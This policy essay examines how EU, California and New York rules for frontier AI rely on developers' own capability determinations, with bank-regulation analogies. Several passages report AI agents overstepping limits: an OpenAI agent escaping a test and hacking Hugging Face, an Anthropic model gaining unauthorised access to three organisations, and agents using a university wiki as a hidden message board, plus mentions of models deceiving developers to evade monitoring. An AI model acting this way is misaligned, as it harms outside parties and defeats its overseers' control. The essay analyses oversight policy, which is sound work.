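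Signatories must always assess four risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. Automated AI research is not one of the four, but Samwald and colleagues include it among the capabilities that a developer should consider when looking for sources of risk. They describe loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and they include risks from models that create or improve AI systems on their own. Signatories therefore have to consider automated research, but the Code contains no threshold equivalent to Anthropic's doubling or OpenAI's fivefold pace.

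The signatory sets that threshold itself. For each of the four risks, it defines tiers based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. The signatory explains which safeguards go with the tiers and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin for uncertainty. If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory should not continue developing, releasing or using the model until it has dealt with it. CSET describes this as a cycle that the developer repeats until every risk is acceptable.

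This second determination can burden the developer much more than the first, because it can delay development. The developer also writes the tiers, runs most of the tests and interprets the results. Suppose Larkfield defines its top loss-of-control tier as "can run a research programme for a month without human direction". Its model manages three weeks and then needs a person to choose the next question. Larkfield can place the model in the tier below and continue development. If it had written "for a week" instead, the same model would have reached the top tier, and Larkfield would have had to show that much stronger safeguards were working.

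The Code limits this freedom, but mostly through terms that need interpreting. The tiers must be "appropriate", and the signatory must justify them. A template framework that METR (2025) wrote for developers suggests what compliance looks like. It sets capability tiers for each of the four risks and describes the safeguards for them. An August version also has a place for developers to estimate when they will reach higher tiers. These forecasts are useful to a regulator because they are harder to distort unnoticed. A company that predicted it would reach a tier in March would have to explain a finding in June that it was still well below it.

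Signatories must also divide responsibility for risk within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It focuses on how to interpret this requirement because developers most need clarification there. If the people responsible for assurance were independent enough to challenge the risk owners, the owners would have to convince at least one sceptical colleague of a convenient determination. That check would be weaker if the same executive wrote the tiers and judged the model.

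### Outside evaluators and the AI Office

The Code normally requires independent outsiders to evaluate the model as well, which Anthropic's policy does not. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a signatory is exempt from this requirement if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or if it can't find suitably qualified evaluators.

The first exemption depends partly on whether the two models perform comparably on benchmarks, so a developer that measures its new model as no more capable than the old one can avoid outside testing, which gives it another reason to prefer a low score. A developer would find it difficult to use this exemption for a model that had clearly improved, but two quite different models could look alike on benchmarks that every recent model has saturated. The second exemption could matter particularly for automated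 research, because few organisations can test for it. The Commission acknowledges that outside evaluation is still developing and that evaluators' methods may be inconsistent at first.

Even when outsiders do test a model, the developer still decides which tier it is in and whether the risk is acceptable.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, receives more information than the public does. Signatories send it their frameworks and, around the time of a model's release, a report that explains why the developer considers the risk acceptable and includes the results of any outside evaluation. The Office should receive these documents without the redactions companies make for the public, except for any that national security law requires. It also receives reports of serious incidents.

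This arrangement gives developers less reason to fear that an honest answer will expose their trade secrets to rivals, because the officials who receive the evidence must keep those secrets confidential. But the officials also have to be able to judge the evidence, which METR found hard even from inside Anthropic.

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer might avoid both steps by not selling the model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for "research, development or prototyping" before placing them on the market, which means first supplying them for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business. A model that a company built for its own AI research and never offered to anyone might therefore fall outside the rules entirely.

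When a company intends to sell a model, the Commission treats the model's life as beginning with the main training run and expects the developer to assess and reduce the risks from then on. On that reading, these duties would cover a period of internal use before release. Applying the rules is harder when a developer keeps its best model for itself and sells a weaker one.

Unreleased models matter for automated research because a developer can use them for it without having customers. METR's judgement that Anthropic's progress had doubled relied heavily on such models. If the Act does not cover them, a developer has no need to understate their capabilities to regulators, because it does not have to report them. A developer could also have less reason to release its most capable model if release triggered the Act's duties, although it would lose revenue by withholding the model.

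The OpenAI agent that escaped in July 2026 hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the incidents raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Lawyers disagree about this. If a court ruled that the Act doesn't cover such models, the same reasoning would probably exempt a model that did research inside a laboratory.

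### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until August 2, 2026. A few days earlier, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff. METR needed 11 weeks for one question at one company, so a unit of that size can't examine many determinations closely.

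The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about Article 55. The AI Office also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which could help because employees are often the only people who know that a public estimate differs from a private one.

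Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that more than 30 developers received requests, mainly companies that were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. He adds that the Commission can fine a developer for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. For example, if Larkfield were asked for its estimate of its own acceleration and sent only the lower half of the range, the answer would be incomplete even if every number in it was true. Weak testing would be harder to punish, since a company can truthfully report that it found nothing.

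Late reporting is also hard to punish. On September 5 OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used an Austrian university wiki as a message board. Two days later the Commission said that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but would not say when the report had arrived. Cornelißen cites press reports that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks. Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay", and outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI complied without knowing the date.

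By September 10 the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Such tests give the EU evidence about hacking ability that is independent of the developer. They would reveal less about automated research, because much of the evidence for that is in a company's own records of its rate of progress.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, says that the Commission's AI Office then questioned the two companies directly because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes further questions in November about the number of incidents, the changes the companies had made in response, and about reports that new models are getting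 harder to monitor. That month the AI Office also briefed the Act's advisory forum about the automation of AI research.

None of this has yet tested a capability determination. The incidents came to light because models attacked other people's systems, but placing a model one tier too low leaves no victim to complain. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, but no rebuttal under the Act or designation against a developer's wishes appears to have become public. Three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, argued in an open letter summarised by Uuk that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, including claims about compute and evaluation results.

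Compute would be easier to verify than evaluation results, which take far more expertise to check, but developers also have the least reason to mislead about it. Checking a judgement about whether a model could run a research programme takes even more expertise. The Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic on December 6, and *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations could open before the end of the month.

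## The frontier AI laws of California and New York

EU officials can challenge the risk tiers that a developer writes for itself, whereas California lets the developer write its own rules and makes it illegal to break them. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), also called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and much of its text comes from California's law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the two laws with a similar one in Illinois. Neither California nor New York sets a threshold for automated AI research.

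GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), which the Carnegie Endowment first published, explains the thinking behind SB 53. Lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. California therefore trusts developers, who have much of the expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them. It also gives government bodies some power to verify the developers' claims.

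### Who California's law covers

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU's figure. The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains such a model or starts to. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, and most of the law's duties apply only to them.

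Those duties concern "catastrophic risk", which has a narrow legal meaning. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A frontier model must also contribute to the harm in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

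Automated AI research is not on this list. If a company's models doubled the pace of its research, or replaced its entire research staff, that alone would not count as a catastrophic risk under the law. Someone would have to argue that the research could foreseeably lead to one of the listed dangers, such as a model that escapes control and causes mass harm. The law therefore covers automated research mainly when a developer chooses to treat it as an early warning in its own framework.

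### A framework the developer writes and must follow

A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer defines its capability thresholds and assesses models against them, and which safeguards it applies as a result. It must also cover the developer's use of outside assessors and how it reviews a model before releasing it or using it extensively inside the company. The law does not set the thresholds, and a developer can meet the requirement on outside assessors by explaining that it makes little use of them.

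Amendments in an earlier draft of California's law, described by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have required developers to state their thresholds in their public reports, disclose when a model exceeded one, and document their response. The final law requires a developer releasing a new frontier model to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. The summary may reveal that the model exceeded a threshold, but the law does not require the developer to state whether it did.

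The developer can also change its framework. It must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification. Larkfield, for example, could legally raise its trigger from a twofold to a threefold speed-up before its next determination, as long as it explained why.

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025, separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which contains the threshold for doubling the pace of progress and remains voluntary. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) lists cyberattacks, biological threats, nuclear risks and loss of control as examples of the risks the compliance framework covers, but does not list automated AI research.

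If the doubling threshold is only in the voluntary policy, as this list suggests, California could not fine Anthropic for failing to follow it. Anthropic also would not have needed a legal justification for its July rewording, and its November finding that it had met the threshold would have had no effect under the state's law. A company that can be fined for breaking any promise has a reason to promise only what the law requires. A separate voluntary policy lets it promise more, so having one isn't necessarily an attempt to avoid scrutiny.

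### Internal use, incidents and whistleblowers

SB 53 covers models that a developer never sells, which the EU's law may not. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. This requirement is the part of the law most relevant to automated research, but the state receives only a summary of what the developer chose to assess. A developer that concluded that faster research posed no catastrophic risk could report that in one sentence. The summaries are confidential, as in the EU, which removes at least one reason to omit information.

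Incident reports depend less on the developer's judgement, but they cover few events. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring counts without any injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

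These definitions excluded the best-known incident of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, said that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his broader 2024 bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it. A doubling in the pace of research would be even further from a reportable incident, because it could happen without anyone outside the company noticing.

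Employees may notice under-reporting at their company. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, SB 53 protects staff who warn a regulator or their employer about violations of the law or about dangers to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such warnings. SB 53's protection applies to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. At Larkfield, that might leave out the analyst who calculated a speed-up of 2.1, if her job was to measure productivity. California's general whistleblower statute would still protect her if she reasonably believed that the company had broken the law, but she would need to know that a low estimate could be illegal.

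### False statements and the good-faith exception

A low estimate can be illegal because SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban does not apply to a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

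To qualify for that exception, a developer must have acted both reasonably and in good faith. If Larkfield's analysts put the speed-up at 2.1 and the company reports 1.6, it has not acted in good faith. If it sincerely believes a figure of 1.6 that it got by informally asking three employees, it may have acted unreasonably despite its good faith. An estimate of 1.9 from a careful study would qualify even if the true figure later turned out to be 2.3.

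Without the exception, developers might declare that they had crossed a threshold just to be safe, or publish as little as possible. But the exception also protects them most when the evidence is most ambiguous. METR's estimates of Anthropic's pace varied so widely that the company could have defended almost any figure near the threshold.

California would struggle to prosecute Anthropic over its August risk report, which expressed less doubt in public than in private. The state would have to show that the public wording was a statement about catastrophic risk, which the law defines without mentioning the pace of research. It would also have to show that the omission was materially misleading. Anthropic could answer that most of the METR researchers involved also doubted that its models had crossed the threshold.

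The law makes deliberate deception easier to prove. A developer may redact trade secrets and security details from its published documents, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted material for five years. In an investigation, the attorney general could compare the unredacted documents with the published versions.

### What a violation costs

The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Larkfield stood to lose $300 million from its 90-day wait, so a single fine would not deter it from under-reporting even if detection were certain. The state would have to prove 300 violations to match what Larkfield saved with a low report. The law does not say how to count violations when a breach lasts for months, so the total could exceed $1 million, but it is unlikely to approach the cost of a serious delay.

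A ruling that a company lied about catastrophic risk may matter more than the fine. It would damage the company's standing with customers and staff, and could help people who sued it for other reasons.

Larkfield's own framework, not SB 53, imposes the wait, so the company could legally remove it by publishing a revision. A developer facing an expensive threshold has little reason to risk lying about its model when it can change the rule instead. The public would see the revision and the stated reasons for it, which is better than a hidden false estimate, but the safeguard would be gone in either case.

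### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over whether a developer had broken its own framework came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as High in cybersecurity under its *Preparedness Framework*. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that these were safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for instance by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

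OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In the safety report released with the model, the company said the extra safeguards were needed only when a model had high cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

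Even if OpenAI was right about the wording, it still had to judge the model's autonomy. It relied on proxy tests and its own experts' opinions, including those of its Safety Advisory Group. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, since an older and weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks alone.

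OpenAI placed the burden of proof differently in its judgements about cybersecurity and autonomy. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* reports that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached High in cybersecurity, but treated it as High to be cautious. The evidence on autonomy was also indirect, yet OpenAI treated the lack of a clear demonstration as enough to rule the capability out. The autonomy judgement spared OpenAI the disputed safeguards, as the incentive argument predicts, although OpenAI may simply have believed that its evidence about autonomy was stronger. The system card also reports that the model did not reach High in AI self-improvement, but the complaint did not involve that finding.

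If OpenAI had rated its model below High in cybersecurity, as the lack of definitive evidence might have allowed, the Midas Project would have had no missing safeguard to point to. OpenAI's caution about one capability exposed it to an accusation about another. Under a binding framework, a developer can face penalties for a high estimate as well as a low one if it hasn't prepared everything the high estimate requires.

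The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny any investigation. No public ruling or penalty appears to have followed, so nobody knows whether a court would accept OpenAI's reading. Calvin raised a similar issue in Fortune in July, during the dispute over OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, asking whether the company planned to have Critical safeguards before going further.

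### New York's RAISE Act

New York lawmakers passed a stricter bill in June 2025. It would have barred developers from deploying frontier models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Whether it covered a developer depended on how much the developer spent on compute. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports.

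According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace it entirely with California's law. She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, compromised by adopting much of California's text and keeping several of New York's provisions. Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 and the amendments on March 27, 2026. The amendments removed the ban on deployment, replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test, and cut the penalties by 90%.

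| | California | New York, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| State body | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
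| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The amended act still requires large developers to publish frameworks and follow them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* adds that the attorney general can sue over false statements and missing reports, but private citizens cannot sue under the act.

Removing the ban on deployment changed developers' incentives more than cutting the penalties did. Under the June bill, a developer that found its model unreasonably dangerous could not have released it, so an honest finding might have cost it the revenue from a whole generation of models. The final law has no such ban, so developers have less reason to understate their models' capabilities, but New York also has less power to stop a dangerous release.

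New York's new office could matter more than the state's fines, because it is part of the Department of Financial Services, which has broad power to make rules as well as enforce them. California's Office of Emergency Services mostly receives documents. If the New York office required developers to report their full range of estimates and the method behind each one, it could make selective reporting much easier to detect without choosing a threshold itself.

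### Federal attempts to override the states

President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025, directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes Hochul's signing of the RAISE Act days later as part of this dispute. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so opponents of such a law would need to win in court or persuade Congress to override it.

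Congress could instead set a minimum that states may exceed. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan released an updated FRONTIER Act in November that would set such a minimum. Her draft also adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement that California's definition lacks. Anthropic has argued that Congress should override state laws only if the federal regime is at least as strong as the measures the company proposes, and only for the specific functions that regime takes over.

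### Training compute and the 10^26 line

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10^26 operations. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) was a response to a proposal about how laboratories might limit the pace of progress, not to SB 53. But 10^26 operations is also the threshold for a frontier model under that California law.

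Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the company's total includes the reinforcement learning that follows the main training run, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post (backslashN, 2026). SB 53 also counts that reinforcement learning, so Anthropic's figure and the legal one appear to measure roughly the same thing.

The law may still apply to Anthropic despite the disclosure, because a company is a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the compute threshold, and "most" allows for several exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks that Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic has also published a compliance framework, which it would have little reason to do if it thought the law did not apply.

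Most of the law's duties apply only to a developer's frontier models, so a company with one model trained on more than 10^26 operations and five trained on less has to apply its framework only to the first. For the other five, the law doesn't require a report on catastrophic risk at release or a summary of the risks from internal use, and its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk doesn't cover them. Anthropic publishes safety documents for smaller models anyway, but another company could do only what the law requires.

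Outsiders can't easily tell which models are below California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Nesov, a specialist who follows these figures closely, had guessed that the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26. After Kaplan's disclosure he concluded that several of them were probably under 10^26, which would make his first estimate for those models at least three times too high. The EU asks developers to notify officials and show their calculations. SB 53 has no such requirement, so California depends on developers to recognise that one of their models is covered.

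Increasingly capable models will probably fall below the line over time. Nesov estimates that if Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations, improvements that became available in 2026 would let a developer build an equally capable model with about 10^26. These numbers are guesses, but the trend is well supported. Automated research would speed it up, as it would for the EU's threshold.

California anticipated part of this problem and requires its Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Only the legislature can change the threshold. Lowering it would restore coverage for a while. It would also cover more developers' models, although the revenue test would still exempt small companies from the heaviest duties.

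### Whether binding rules make thresholds vaguer

When a state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, the company has a reason to write rules that are hard to break. Suppose Larkfield's lawyers compare two drafts. One requires a 90-day wait if AI has doubled the pace of research. The other requires "appropriate additional precautions" if senior leadership concludes that the acceleration is substantial. An internal estimate that AI has made research 2.1 times as fast would be strong evidence of a breach under the first draft but weak evidence under the second, so Larkfield would not need to understate the estimate if it adopted the second.

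OpenAI's defence in the Midas dispute shows how loose wording can help a company. OpenAI cited the ambiguity of its own framework, and its accusers could not simply point to a number. Anthropic keeps its compliance framework separate from its more specific voluntary policy, which is also consistent with the worry that companies benefit from vague compliance frameworks.

There is little evidence yet that the law has made companies' frameworks vaguer. OpenAI wrote the disputed framework in April 2025, months before Newsom signed SB 53, and Google DeepMind's threshold of "substantial" acceleration also dates from before the law took effect. Anthropic made its definition of dramatic acceleration more detailed in 2026, though in a document that the state probably doesn't enforce. A better test would be to check whether numbers disappear from successive versions of the binding frameworks over several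 years.

Vague commitments also carry legal risk, because a company that has promised "appropriate" precautions can't be sure that an attorney general will agree its precautions were appropriate. Careful lawyers may prefer a precise rule that they are confident of meeting, such as a promise to act at a twofold speed-up, because the company would know when it had complied. This preference could lead companies to set exact but very high thresholds, such as a tenfold speed-up, which would be easy to enforce but would almost never apply.

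The case for leaving thresholds flexible is that precise ones go out of date. SB 53's compute threshold is precise, but the legislature chose it in 2025, and by the end of 2026 some frontier models were below it. Company thresholds have gone out of date just as quickly. If California had written Anthropic's discarded entry-level researcher test into law, developers might still have to survey their staff to apply it. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 before it passed and later praised the flexibility it gives developers in carrying out their safety measures.

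Pretraining loss might work better than compute as a long-term threshold. It measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on it. Loss falls when algorithms improve, even if compute stays the same, so a more efficient model could not avoid the limit as easily. But a threshold that is easy to measure seems to give developers a reason to improve whatever it leaves out. Kaplan objects that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

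A law can be flexible without leaving every judgement to the developer, and California is already moving away from relying on developers in this way. Governor Newsom recently signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which sets up a registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. On November 18, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that go much further. The state, not the companies, would set baseline standards, and developers would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has pledged to move quickly on legislation, according to *Newsom's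 AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026).

Under these proposals, developers would no longer write the standards or do all of the measuring. They would also have a much stronger motive to understate capabilities, since crossing a threshold could trigger a cap on self-improvement that holds back a company's whole research programme. Independent testers would have to be good enough to offset that motive. The governor's office describes recursive self-improvement as a model designing its own successor "without human input". If that phrase became the legal test, a company could keep one researcher to approve each design and argue that it had never reached the threshold.

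## Evidence from banks, small companies and aircraft certification

Companies have made too few determinations about automated AI research to show whether developers tend to under-report. Banking and securities law have had comparable rules for much longer, and economists have compared what firms reported under them with what happened later. The evidence from aviation is a single case, but official investigators examined it closely.

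### How banks came to measure their own risk

A bank must fund part of its business with shareholders' money, called equity capital, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. A bank that takes more risk should hold more capital, but a large bank is so complex that regulators struggle to measure its risk at a reasonable cost. In 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, published guidelines that let a bank use its own statistical model to help determine how much capital it needs for its trading.

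The bank's model estimates value at risk, the loss the bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, explain that regulators scale this figure up to ten days and multiply it by at least three to get the capital requirement. The bank decides how many years of past prices to use, how volatile to assume each asset is, and how closely to assume different assets move together, and each choice can change the estimate substantially.

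Regulators check the model afterwards by counting exceptions, the days on which the bank lost more than its reported value at risk.

| Zone | Exceptions in the past year | Multiplier | Regulator's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3 | No special scrutiny |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | Between 3 and 4 | The bank must show that its model is sound |
| Red | 10 or more | 4 | The regulator may suspend the model |

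Suppose a bank's honest ten-day figure is $500 million, so it needs $1.5 billion of capital. If it reports $400 million, it needs only $1.2 billion. If it later falls into the Red zone, the higher multiplier would raise its requirement to $1.6 billion, just $100 million more than an honest report would have required from the start. Losing permission to use its own model would hurt more, but the bank might never have enough exceptions for that to happen. In the meantime, it has avoided raising $300 million from shareholders, perhaps when few of them wanted to invest.

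### Trading losses at 16 banks

Begley and colleagues tested whether banks respond to this incentive. They collected 497 quarterly observations from 16 commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. An accurate model should produce about 0.63 exceptions a quarter, and the banks averaged 0.54 over the whole period. But the average was only 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, rose to 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, and fell to 0.15 after that.

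A jump in exceptions during the crisis proves little, because the crisis surprised many honest people. The differences between banks are more revealing. When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, over twice the average. The researchers compared each bank with its own usual record and with other banks in the same quarter, so neither a lasting lack of skill nor a general market shock would explain the result. Extra risk-taking wouldn't explain it either, because a bank that took more risk and measured it accurately would report a higher value at risk, and its losses would still exceed that figure on one day in 100.

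Begley and colleagues estimate that the effect corresponds to under-reporting risk by about 20%. It was larger at banks with big trading businesses and at banks whose share prices had just fallen. The reports were least reliable in the quarter after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, when regulators most needed them. In that quarter, the same drop in capital was associated with 4.35 extra exceptions.

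Another possible explanation is that banks badly prepared for the crisis lost capital and had failing models at the same time, without intending to mislead. To separate the two explanations, Begley and colleagues looked at the boundary between the Green and Yellow zones. A Green bank has a reason to report cautiously, to avoid the scrutiny that comes with Yellow, while a bank that already expects to be in Yellow has less to lose from another exception. Banks with four to eight exceptions over the past three quarters had an average of 2.38 in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks with three or fewer.

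This comparison is less convincing than the main result. Only 24 of the 445 observations were in the Yellow group, and a run of exceptions is also a sign of a bad model. However, the gap barely changed when the researchers compared only banks with two to seven recent exceptions, whose models were probably more alike. Under-reporting is still the better explanation for the overall pattern, though bad models may have contributed.

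The same data also contain evidence that banks overstated their risk. Before the crisis they had 0.09 exceptions a quarter, about a seventh as many as accurate estimates would have produced. Begley and colleagues cite an earlier study by Berkowitz and O'Brien that also found cautious estimates, at six large US banks between 1998 and 2000. Wanting to stay in the Green zone may explain some of this caution. A bank with plenty of capital saves little by under-reporting its risk, so avoiding the trouble that exceptions bring can matter more to it.

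The timing of a cost therefore matters as well as its size. Begley and colleagues point out that Kaplow and Shavell's model of self-reporting does not allow for capital being more expensive when a bank reports than when the regulator punishes it. An AI developer could be in a similar position. A 90-day delay might be tolerable in a quiet year but ruinous just before a rival's release, while a fine for under-reporting would come much later. A penalty that looks large enough on average could be too small to deter under-reporting when the developer is deciding whether to report.

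A regulator can try to correct for the incentive to under-report. *Banks Next Top Model* (2022) works out how to set capital requirements and penalties together so that a bank does best by disclosing its true risk. But the penalties depend on later evidence of whether the bank's estimate was too low.

### Defaults on German loans

Lending provides a cleaner comparison, because banks estimated how likely borrowers were to default under two sets of rules. Under the traditional approach, a bank's own estimate did not affect the capital it had to hold against a loan. Germany then introduced an approach in which that estimate helps determine the required capital.

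In *The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) used records of individual loans to study the change and found that banks systematically under-reported risk, especially where they had more to gain. In a working-paper version, Behn and colleagues put the gap between predicted and actual default rates at 0.5 to 1 percentage point. With a gap of that size, a bank that expected 15 of every 1,000 loans to default would see 20 to 25 default.

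A general economic downturn could produce such a gap, but it should also have affected loans that remained under the traditional approach. *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, an earlier paper on the same reform, found no such error in the estimates for those loans. Unintentional flaws in the new models might explain the difference between the two groups, but they would not obviously be worst at the banks that gained most.

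The interest rates on the loans also suggest that banks recognised risk that was missing from their regulatory estimates, since lenders usually charge more when they expect more defaults. *The limits of model-based regulation*, another version of the study, reports that loans made under the new approach had higher interest rates and higher default and loss rates, but needed less capital for their size.

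This suggests that an investigator could test an AI developer's threshold estimate without knowing the true speed-up, by comparing it with the estimate the developer uses for its own planning. If Larkfield bought chips and scheduled releases on the assumption that AI had made its research 2.3 times as fast, but used 1.8 in its determination, it would have to explain the difference. The investigator would need access to the company's internal plans, and the difference could have an innocent explanation, such as the two figures measuring different things.

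### Small companies below $75 million

Securities law is closer to an AI threshold in one way, because a company is either over a line or under it. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals, requires managers to assess their company's internal controls, the procedures meant to keep its accounts accurate. It also requires an outside auditor to check them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) repeatedly postponed both duties for companies with a public float (the market value of shares not held by insiders) below $75 million. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted these smaller companies from the auditor's check.

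*The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016) explains that much of the cost is fixed, so it burdens small companies most. An SEC survey put the average cost of complying with Section 404 at $770,000 for companies below the line, about 1% of a $75 million float. Crossing the line was also hard to undo. Until December 2005, a company could do so only if its float and revenue both stayed below $25 million for two years.

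In *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008) examined 6,946 annual observations of companies with market values up to $150 million. They compared companies under the $75 million line with companies already over it, which had little to gain from shrinking slightly, and measured how the difference between the two groups changed after the act. Companies under the line became 8.5 percentage points more likely, relative to those over it, to be below $75 million a year later.

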